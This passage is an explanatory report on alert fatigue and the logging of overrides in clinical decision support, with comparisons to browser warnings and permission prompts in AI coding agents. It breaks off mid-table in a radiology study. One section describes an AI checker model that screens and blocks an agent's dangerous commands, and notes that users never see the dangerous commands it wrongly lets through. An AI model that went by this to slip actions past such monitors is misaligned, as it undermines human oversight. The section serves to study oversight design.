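A newer review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts in general, most of which interrupted the user. Almost all reported better prescribing. Besides the Philadelphia delays, the review mentions that surgical wound infections increased after the introduction of an alert intended to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics for heart surgery. Like the Philadelphia alert, it was meant to stop unnecessary treatment, and some patients may have lost treatment they needed.

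### A supervisor's approval in child welfare

Outside medicine, the second person is often the user's supervisor. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score each case from 1 to 20. One of the tool's models predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from the home. If this model's score is 18 or higher, the case is labeled a "mandatory screen-in" and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. Workers can investigate a low-scoring case without this approval.

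A software fault then created an accidental experiment when some database queries wrongly returned zeros, which made the tool display scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers saw and did through the end of 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, so they overrode it about a third of the time, even though this required approval. The rate was 57% where the label was a mistake, so workers were somewhat better than chance at spotting bad labels but still followed more than half of them. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. A "mistake" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, and that score could also be wrong about the child.

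Before the tool arrived, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. This increase can't be clearly attributed to the approval rule, because the scores were introduced at the same time. Among cases that deserved the label, workers investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the fault had lowered the removal score by more than 12 points. Those cases had no label, so workers could drop them without approval. If the need for approval had strongly influenced workers, they should have investigated fewer of these cases. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the fault didn't affect cases at random.

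Workers could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which often contained the information the tool had lost. They had also learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts probably helped, and they question whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

The study counts only final decisions, so it doesn't show how supervisors affected them. A case that a worker wanted to drop but a supervisor insisted on investigating looks the same as one that the worker never questioned. Supervisors may have caught careless refusals, or they may have approved nearly all refusals and added only a delay.

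### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a reaction to infection, can kill quickly, so hospitals use software to flag patients who may have it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells the experience of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center. When an alert flagged one of her patients, Beebe was sure it was wrong because the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient unless a physician approved otherwise.

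The emergency department at UC San Diego gives nurses more say. In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, the physician Wardi explains that the software notifies the nurse, who judges whether the doctor needs to know immediately. Nurses there have at most four patients each, while a doctor may have more than a dozen. If workloads are similar elsewhere, a rule like the one Beebe described moves the decision from the person who sees the patient most to someone harder to reach. The weakness of the San Diego arrangement is that a nurse who wrongly dismisses an alert may be the only person who has seen it.

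Scientific American describes a case in which a doctor's involvement helped. In response to a sepsis alert, a charge nurse, who supervises the other nurses on a shift, told an emergency nurse named Hart to give a woman intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he feared that the extra fluid would end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

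The physician did more than approve the override, because the patient needed treatment that Hart's refusal alone would not have provided. But the charge nurse had already sided with the alert, and the physician stepped in only because he or she was close enough to hear. Neither Hart's story nor Beebe's shows how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert.

### When a second signature is worth the wait

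Whether requiring approval improves decisions depends on how often the people asking for it are wrong. Suppose staff ask to override 100 recommendations and 20 of the requests are mistaken. A fairly good approver rejects 15 of the mistaken requests and 4 of the 80 sound ones. The result is 11 fewer wrong decisions, but the other 76 sound overrides are delayed. If the delay harms each of those patients more than about a seventh as much as a wrong decision would, requiring approval does more harm than good.

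Now suppose the staff are more skilled and only four of their 100 requests are mistaken. The same approver, with the same accuracy, turns down three of the four mistaken requests and about five of the 96 sound ones. The rule then makes decisions worse, even if nobody has to wait. Neither calculation includes the sound overrides that staff never request because asking is too much trouble.

An approver is most useful when they know something the user doesn't. A pharmacist may know more about a drug interaction than a first-year resident, which is a good reason to require the two to talk. A doctor who reads the same alert as the nurse has little to add until they see the patient. The doctor's seniority is no substitute for seeing the patient, and it can make the nurse less willing to argue.

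The harm from waiting also depends on what happens in the meantime. A child-protection worker who can't reach a supervisor may investigate a family unnecessarily, whereas each of the four Philadelphia patients went without a drug they needed immediately. Hospitals could reduce that danger by having the software page the pharmacist as soon as it blocks an order, so that the pharmacist could call a distracted doctor. Strom suggested only that a simpler process might reduce the delays, and his trial did not test one. In the control group, pharmacists called the doctors, who went ahead with the combination more than 86% of the time. An automatic page would combine that call with the block, but a patient would still have to wait if the pharmacist was busy.

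## Alert fatigue when dismissal takes one click

Most medication warnings are easier to dismiss than the one at the Philadelphia hospitals, which was so hard to get past that four patients waited for drugs they needed. Doctors can dismiss most warnings in a click or two, and they usually do. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Allergy warnings can be overridden even more often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians at a large teaching hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy warnings that appeared in 2023.

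Alert acceptance rates depend on what researchers count. A doctor may dismiss a warning about a dose and then lower the dose later in the day. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles, three of which measured acceptance both from the buttons doctors clicked and from later changes in the patient's chart. In one, doctors accepted 18% of alerts by the first measure and 47% by the second. Some of those later changes would have happened without any alert, so the true figure is probably between the two.

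### How many overrides are justified

Many alerts deserve to be ignored, so a high override rate isn't necessarily bad. Pharmacists or doctors find out how many by reading patients' charts and judging each override against guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies of overrides. The table gives the lowest and highest results the paper lists for each type of alert, which don't always match the ranges in the paper's summary.

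| What the alert is about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 61–85% | 57–83% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Reviewers consistently judged most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts appropriate, so hospitals could probably remove many of those alerts. The results for drug-interaction alerts vary too much for a general conclusion, and newer research hasn't resolved this. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that between 3.2% and over 90% of overrides of these alerts were inappropriate, depending on the study. Part of the variation must come from the reviewers' standards. Reviewers often accept "will monitor" as a good reason,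 but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where a prescriber had promised it.

Pharmacists' responses to overrides also help show whether the overrides were justified. At the teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about interactions that the software classed as very severe. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one pair of blood thinners. The software also checked too long a period, so it presumably flagged some patients who had stopped one drug before starting the other.

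### Why most alerts are false when danger is rare

Even fairly accurate software gives mostly false alarms if few orders are dangerous. Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, of which 10 are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. It produces 9 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts are right. Catching all 10 dangerous orders would raise that figure to about 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would instead leave about 10 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones, so nearly half of all alerts would be right.

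When nine of 108 alerts flag dangerous orders, a doctor who reads every alert and judges perfectly overrides the other 99, or 92%. A doctor who overrides all 108 without reading them has an override rate of 100%, and a reviewer would call 92% of those overrides appropriate. A hospital that looked only at these rates could easily miss that the second doctor let nine dangerous orders through.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites studies in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant. Most results fell between 20% and 40%. The highest rates came from software that took account of the patient's other illnesses and test results.

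An alert can also be correct but useless. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of them high-severity, and rated the content of 82.7% as appropriate. But a correct warning that two drugs can interact may not help a patient who has taken both safely for years. At the Alabama hospital, 70% of the allergy alerts were for a drug the patient had already received. Only 9.7% of all allergy alerts appeared because the doctor had ordered the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs.

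### Overload, disbelief and habit

Researchers have used the term "alert fatigue" loosely. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. AHRQ considers the evidence very weak that clinical decision support systems cause a high degree of fatigue, although it has moderate confidence that override rates are high.

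Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert. Fatigued users should override all types at similar rates, whereas users who underestimate one danger should mostly respond wrongly to alerts about that danger. By this test, the Alabama results look like fatigue. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9% of the rest. They also overrode 98.8% of alerts where the hospital had no record of giving the patient the drug before, so a record of safe use can't explain those overrides.

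One possible cause of alert fatigue is overload, since people can attend to only so much at once. Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested this in 2017 using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The number of patients they saw made no difference, which suggests that competing alerts were more of a problem than a busy day.

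Users may also stop believing an alert once they learn that it is usually irrelevant. In Ancker's study, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true.

If disbelief is the main problem, a well-aimed alert should keep its effect. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes an alert about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down the drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already had such a painkiller, but about 4% of the others. Rheumatologists, who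 prescribe these drugs routinely, overrode 57%, while emergency departments overrode 4%.

Habituation is a more automatic process, in which the brain responds less to something it has seen before, whether or not it was useful. In a brain-scanning study published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning, but less if its appearance kept changing. In a later three-week experiment, the same group showed people warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller for people whose warnings changed in appearance. Changing the appearance didn't make the warnings more accurate, so disbelief can't explain that difference.

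Habituation doesn't fully explain alert fatigue either, because clinicians in Ancker's study did not become less responsive to newly introduced reminders over time. A hospital can counter habituation by redesigning the alert box, but if doctors have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, a new design will probably regain their attention only until they learn that again.

### Tiers, redesigns and the right recipient

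Many hospitals *tier* their alerts, grading them by danger so that, for example, only the severe ones interrupt. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that prescribers accepted more advice when alerts were tiered, when overrides required a reason, or when the software offered shortcuts for common corrections. The clearer difference was between pop-ups that interrupted prescribers, who accepted about 39% of the advice in 15 studies, and other arrangements, in which they accepted 62% in seven studies. In four of those seven, the software alerted a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber.

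Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists give advice more politely than on-screen alerts do and filter out what is irrelevant. The filtering alone could have a large effect. If a pharmacist received the 108 alerts in the example above and passed on the nine true ones with nine of the false ones, half of the alerts reaching the doctor would be correct. The other 90 false alarms would still take up the pharmacist's time, and pharmacists can develop alert fatigue too. The comparison covers only a few systems, in different hospitals and for different drugs.

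Other research is more favorable to tiering. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in 2009 and found that prescribers accepted 29% of moderately severe interaction alerts at the hospital that tiered its alerts and 10% at the one that didn't. Acceptance of the most severe alerts was 100% and 34%, respectively, but the hospital with tiering had made those alerts hard stops. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022) cites a study in which the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts and 4.75 times as high for better displayed ones. That study was retrospective, and most of the influences in the review are supported by only one study each.

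Hospitals can also remove alerts, but a higher acceptance rate afterwards may not mean that they prevent more errors. If the hospital in the example switched off 50 of its 99 false alerts and doctors still heeded only the nine true ones, acceptance would rise from 8% to 16% without preventing any more errors. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes a hospital that suppressed its intermediate interaction alerts and saw acceptance rise from 2.1% to 3.9%. The number of alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, so clinicians accepted roughly 400 before the change and 170 after it. Those totals may cover periods of different lengths, but they show why a hospital should count the errors it prevents as well as track its acceptance rate.

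Alert systems that use better information about the patient can produce fewer false alarms without missing more dangers. AHRQ describes a study that ran two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored its alerts to each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and detected more of the real problems.

An alert's timing and recipient also matter, regardless of whether its medical advice is right. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about a new patient's home medicines that appears if the doctor starts checking them before the pharmacist has finished. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician explained that alerts that appear when clinicians open a chart get in the way of what they opened it to do.

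Alerts that users mostly override can still do some good. Most of the studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts improved prescribing, though the proportion was lower among randomised trials (8 of 13) than among other designs (50 of 56). Alerts based on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, while interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10.

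### Warnings in web browsers

Web browsers provide far larger samples than hospitals do. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings in Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. When the browser couldn't verify that a connection was secure, Chrome users continued to the site 70.2% of the time and Firefox users about a third of the time. Continuing took one click in Chrome and several in Firefox, but Firefox remembered earlier decisions by default, so its users saw fewer repeats. When Felt and other researchers showed Chrome users a copy of the Firefox warning, those users continued less often than with Chrome's own warning, but still more often than Firefox users.

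Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). They made a button for returning to safety the most prominent thing on the page. To continue, the user had to open an "Advanced" section and then click a plain link. Nearly 30% more of all users who saw the warning stayed away from the site. The researchers also wanted users to understand the threat, but reported that they failed at this. Because the redesign introduced the prominent button and the extra step together, the result doesn't show how much the added friction contributed.

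It also doesn't show that people made better decisions. Google researchers later reported in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (2017) that harmless faults, such as a computer's clock being wrong, trigger hundreds of millions of these warnings a month. Most people who turn back are therefore probably leaving a safe site. This usually matters little because they can read something else, whereas a doctor who heeds a false alarm has to find another drug.

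After a field experiment with six policies, Google also changed Chrome in 2015 to remember for a week that a user had chosen to continue past a warning. This spared people who had already decided from repeated warnings, while still giving them a chance to change their minds later.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer, and many ask permission before doing anything risky. The user can accept a proposed command with one keypress, so a tired programmer accepts the machine's recommendation, while a tired doctor overrides it. Both are choosing whichever response dismisses the prompt and lets them continue working, but the programmer's fatigue can look like automation bias and the doctor's like algorithm aversion.

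Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a user may reject a plan just to ask for a different design.

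Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would notice. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly would also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue that built up during the session can't be the main explanation, since about five in six testers didn't refuse the command even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or worried less because the project wasn't their own.

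Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Air traffic controllers had similarly disabled a low-altitude alarm before a 1997 plane crash because it gave so many false warnings, according to Hussain and colleagues.

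Anthropic responded by asking people less often. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used an "auto mode" by default, in which a second AI model checks commands and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions went on. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip this check, much as a tiered hospital system doesn't interrupt doctors over minor risks.

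When the checker blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm rarely takes up the user's time. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. This arrangement resembles the pharmacist who screens alerts before phoning the doctor. It has the same weakness, because the user never sees a dangerous command that the checker wrongly allows. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

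### What a reason for every dismissal would cost

A hospital worried about one-click dismissals might require a written reason for each one. Suppose that typing a reason takes 20 seconds and that the doctors who receive the 108 alerts can spare 30 minutes in total for them. Writing reasons for the 99 false alerts would take 33 minutes, which is more time than the doctors have, even before counting the time needed to read the alerts. Doctors would also have to justify 11 correct overrides for every dangerous order that the software caught.

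Doctors can save time most easily by not reading the alerts and pasting in the same reason every time. Doctors at the Alabama hospital told researchers that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the one already selected. Once this becomes a habit, they give the nine true alerts the same reason as the rest. Requiring a reason then adds work without making doctors think about the alerts, and gives them more cause to resent the next one.

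The antibiotic prompt described earlier had a better chance of working because most of its alerts were correct. If the hospital in the example first cut its false-alarm rate to 1%, the doctors would spend just over three minutes in total giving reasons for the ten or so remaining false alerts. They would have nearly a minute and a half left to think about each alert.

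## What override logs record and what they miss

A doctor who picks a meaningless reason just to close an alert still adds an entry to the override log. Hospitals use these entries to find faulty alerts and judge how staff respond to alerts. Both uses depend on how much an entry reveals about the decision to override.

### From the click to the database

In another invented case, a doctor orders the antibiotic clarithromycin for a patient who already takes simvastatin to lower cholesterol. The two drugs together can cause severe muscle damage, so an alert appears. The doctor agrees with it and wants to stop the simvastatin for a week, but the alert only lets her cancel the antibiotic. She overrides the alert, picks a reason from the list, types a short comment and goes to another screen to stop the simvastatin.

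| Field | What the software stores | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:14:09 | Whether she had read the chart first |
| User | Her name | Whether a senior colleague had told her to order the drug |
| Action | Override | Whether she agreed with the alert |
| Listed reason | "Will stop other drug" | Whether she stopped it |
| Comment | "holding statin 7d" | Whether anyone will read it |

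Counting overrides can make clinicians who agreed with a warning look as if they ignored it. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers a year of interaction alerts from ten American sites, where clinicians overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts. In nearly 12,000 of those overrides, the clinician chose a reason that meant they agreed with the alert. Some of the systems did not let clinicians use the alert window to stop the drug a patient was already taking.

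The ten sites offered 177 different override reasons between them, on lists of three to 100. Half of these reasons, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with drug interactions. Seven sites offered at least one irrelevant reason, often because they used the same list for every kind of medication alert. Clinicians picked irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, so some were clearly clicking any reason that would close the window.

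Three kinds of reason made up 78% of those recorded: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. But one site, which required a reason every time, supplied two thirds of all the reasons, so the 78% largely reflects the 16 options on that site's list. Only half of the sites offered monitoring or precautions, the most common kind of reason, as an option. Differences in the reasons doctors give at two hospitals may therefore mostly reflect differences in the hospitals' lists.

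Free text could capture reasons that a list omits, but people often leave the box empty or type nonsense. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides in American primary care. Doctors picked "other" for 98 of them and gave an explanation for only 18 of those. UK Home Office officials have similarly overused a "not listed" option. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that users at two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 38% of about 4.2 million overrides. For another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. They typed something in only 13,461 cases, and about two thirds of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

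Even a clear override reason may not reach the person who needs it. Wright and colleagues found that some doctors overrode alerts with the reason "defer to pharmacist", although other staff often can't see override reasons and the software may not send the question to the pharmacist. The doctor may then assume the pharmacist is checking the order while the pharmacist is unaware of the question.

Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville review override comments more carefully. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a nightly search that collects the previous day's override comments, except those on medication warnings, and emails them to a team. The team reads them every working day, checks patients' charts and sometimes replies. The two health systems received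 623,270 comments between January 2019 and June 2022, although users commented on fewer than 2% of alerts.

### What angry comments reveal

The daily email grew out of a chance discovery at Partners HealthCare (now Mass General Brigham). A student reviewing overrides noticed how annoyed some comments sounded. Aaron and colleagues then tested whether such comments could reveal which alerts were faulty.

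Over almost 22 months, 282 of the hospital group's alert rules produced at least one alert. The researchers took the 120 rules that had at least ten comments and selected up to 50 comments for each. A reviewer compared these with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the first reviewer's judgment. They called a rule broken if even one alert appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the rule worked as written but ignored something important in the chart, they called it improvable.

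Of the 120 rules investigated, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 had neither fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 26.6% of all active rules. A single bad alert was enough for a rule to count as broken, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of alerts were wrong. The true number of faulty rules could easily be higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and a rule that wrongly fails to produce an alert gives users nothing to comment on.

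The comments often identified the fault. One user, alerted to prescribe a beta blocker because the rule did not recognise carvedilol as one, wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Another rule triggered alerts for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, even if they used it only as eye drops. A third flagged a potassium result as missing whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number. Fixing that rule cut its alerts from 977 a week to 474. A reason chosen from a list, such as "not applicable", would have given the repair team much less information.

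Because reading all 36,369 comments would take a long time, the researchers tried three ways of ranking the 120 rules so that staff could check the most suspicious first. The simplest, ranking rules by how often users commented, did worse than random selection. Only eight of its top 20 rules were faulty, compared with about 12 expected in a random 20.

A list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance identified faulty rules much better than comment frequency did. The researchers ranked rules by the share of their comments that contained something on the list, and 16 of the top 20 were faulty. They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses the words in a comment to estimate whether it deserves investigation. Seventeen of its top 20 rules were faulty, but someone first had to label ten comments for every rule by hand. The chance that a method ranked a randomly chosen faulty rule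 above a randomly chosen sound one was 72% for the word list, 74% for the classifier and 49% for comment frequency. The hospital group decided against the classifier because comments averaged only 25 characters and staff could read each day's batch in full.

Daily reading of users' comments on alerts uncovered a problem with carvedilol that had also come up years earlier. An alert warned anaesthetists that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, and one user replied that the patient had. Rubins and colleagues report that adding carvedilol to the alert's list of beta blockers cut its frequency by 97%. Most comments are less useful. In a sample of 200, 19% pointed to an alert that should not have appeared, 14% pointed to one that had reached the wrong person, and 22% gave only a clinical reason for the override.

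### Sorting and summarising the reasons

Hospitals can't easily pool what they learn from overrides because each words its reasons differently. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* sorts reasons from 30 articles and six organisations into six groups, to give analysts a common set of categories. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) wrote it for AHRQ, the US health-research agency.

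| Why the user overrode the advice | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not apply to the patient | "Patient is not pregnant" |
| It came at a bad moment or to the wrong person | "I have not yet seen the patient" |
| The user disputes the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines" |
| The user is concerned about the effect on health | "Benefit outweighs risk" |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Cultural concerns" |
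| It is inconvenient or not feasible | "Cost concerns" |

"Patient refused", with no further explanation, falls outside the taxonomy's six groups. Boxwala and colleagues included it because hospitals use it so often, but they would prefer software to ask why the patient refused, for example because of the price or fear of discomfort. Experts reviewed the taxonomy, but it has not been formally validated. It also has no category for dismissing an alert without reading it, probably because software rarely offers that reason and few people would choose it.

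Language models can help read override comments. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could summarise the reasons given in 3,919 comments on eight alerts at Vanderbilt. Two physicians summarised the same comments, and five experts rated all the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the experts rated GPT-4's summaries 3.4 for completeness and the physicians' summaries 2.7. The scores for clarity, accuracy and usefulness were similar. One physician misread "ambulatory" as meaning the patient was in an outpatient clinic, when the comments meant the patient was up and walking.

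Liu and colleagues estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17, so a hospital no longer needs many staff hours to find the common complaints. The experiment did not test whether the summaries led to better alerts. A summary can also omit details that the team fixing an alert needs. GPT-4 grouped some comments under "specific medical circumstances", while a physician's summary identified an alert that checked the timing of a blood test incorrectly.

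### The mistakes nobody refused

The comments in an override log come only from users who rejected a recommendation. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and users reject 60 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. The comments would cover those 90 rejections but not the 40 wrong recommendations that users accepted.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
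| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right recommendations | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The override log holds 90 rejections. If experts review all of them, they will find that 60 were sound but learn nothing about the 40 errors that users accepted. The same 90 entries could come from a tool that made 60 errors, all of which users caught, or from one that made 500 errors, of which users accepted 440.

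Now suppose that each recommendation is a yes-or-no decision and the developers retrain the tool to match users' final decisions. If it learns them perfectly and is run on the same cases again, it will repeat the 40 errors that users accepted and copy the 30 mistakes they made by rejecting good advice. Its errors fall from 100 to 70, but users now agree with every recommendation, so the override rate drops from 9% to zero. Managers would see a tool that nobody disputes, although 7% of its recommendations are wrong. The developers would have no new overrides to learn from.

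Rating staff on the override log can reward those who make more wrong decisions. If the figures in the table belong to one doctor, that doctor overrides the tool 9% of the time, and two thirds of those overrides are sound. A colleague handles 1,000 similar recommendations, rejects ten of the 100 wrong ones and accepts everything else. The colleague overrides the tool only 1% of the time, and every override is sound, but the colleague makes 90 wrong decisions compared with the first doctor's 70.

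A hospital can find accepted errors by reviewing a random sample of acceptances. If it checked 100 of the 910, it would expect to find about four errors. Finding four would give only a rough estimate, from about 10 to 90 errors among the 910, but the override log can't provide any estimate.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when a tool learns from overrides that have little to do with the quality of its advice. Guidelines recommend drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for many people with heart failure. Suppose 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject this advice because they are unsure how to start the treatment, and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A tool trained on their responses would rate the drug as a poor choice and stop recommending it. Doctors could then no longer accept or reject the recommendation, so the tool would get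 no new evidence that its original advice was right.

Singh and colleagues propose estimating each clinician's skill in each area of medicine and giving more weight to the skilled ones. The estimate depends partly on how well the clinician's choices match what the model already ranks highly, so a doctor who is right when the model and most colleagues are wrong could be rated as unskilled. They recognise this circularity and would check the retrained model against patient outcomes. They also suggest occasionally showing recommendations that the model currently ranks low. The paper has no results yet to show whether the framework works.

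### When the log can be used against the user

Wright and colleagues list several common purposes for collecting override reasons, including improving alerts and having evidence ready if someone alleges malpractice. A comment box can serve both purposes, but they call for different comments. When a doctor types "you are stupid" at a broken alert, as one Partners user did, the comment helps the repair team find the fault. A doctor who imagines a lawyer reading the entry would probably choose "benefit outweighs risk", and a search for annoyed words would miss the fault.

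Doctors have some reason for caution. In a 2014 article from the American College of Physicians, a malpractice insurer's medical director said that overriding an alert is often appropriate, but that doctors may not realise the health record documents it. The American Medical Association's *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue* adds that the software tracks what doctors don't click and can record how long they spend on a page. *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (2018) warns emergency physicians that a patient's lawyer can present an unexplained override as negligence. It advises them to write their reasoning in the patient's notes if the alert has no space for it.

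Fear of lawsuits may also help explain why there are so many alerts to override. Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argue in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that excessive warnings may increase the legal risk for doctors who ignore them, while software vendors may resist removing warnings because they fear being sued themselves.

Fear of review can change users' decisions as well as their comments. Suppose the users in the table learn that managers will review every override, and they stop making 15 of their sound rejections and 15 of their mistaken ones. The log now holds 60 rejections, 45 of them sound, so the sound share has risen from 67% to 75%. This looks like progress, but users now accept 55 errors instead of 40, and the total number of wrong decisions is still 70.

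A separate channel for complaints might encourage franker comments. At the two health systems that Rubins and colleagues studied, alerts also carry a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking one opens a feedback form, and the software stores the answers outside the health record. When one of the systems accidentally switched on an anaesthesia warning for every adult patient, complaints began arriving through the form within minutes of clinics opening, and staff fixed the mistake within four hours of its being made. But users left only 2,639 comments this way, compared with 623,270 in the override boxes. The team also receives the user's name with each comment, which lets it reply but may put off anyone who fears trouble.

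### Keeping or deleting the AI's opinion

Radiologists face a similar problem when they disagree with software that marks an X-ray as abnormal. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on patients' images. It also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot experiment on whether radiologists are less willing to contradict AI software when its opinion is kept on file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen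 the results and made 12 of them wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one of these sessions that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that they would be deleted. The researchers excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story and missing the difference between keeping and deleting the results.

| Radiologists' errors on the X-rays where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
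|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient sent for a scan (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
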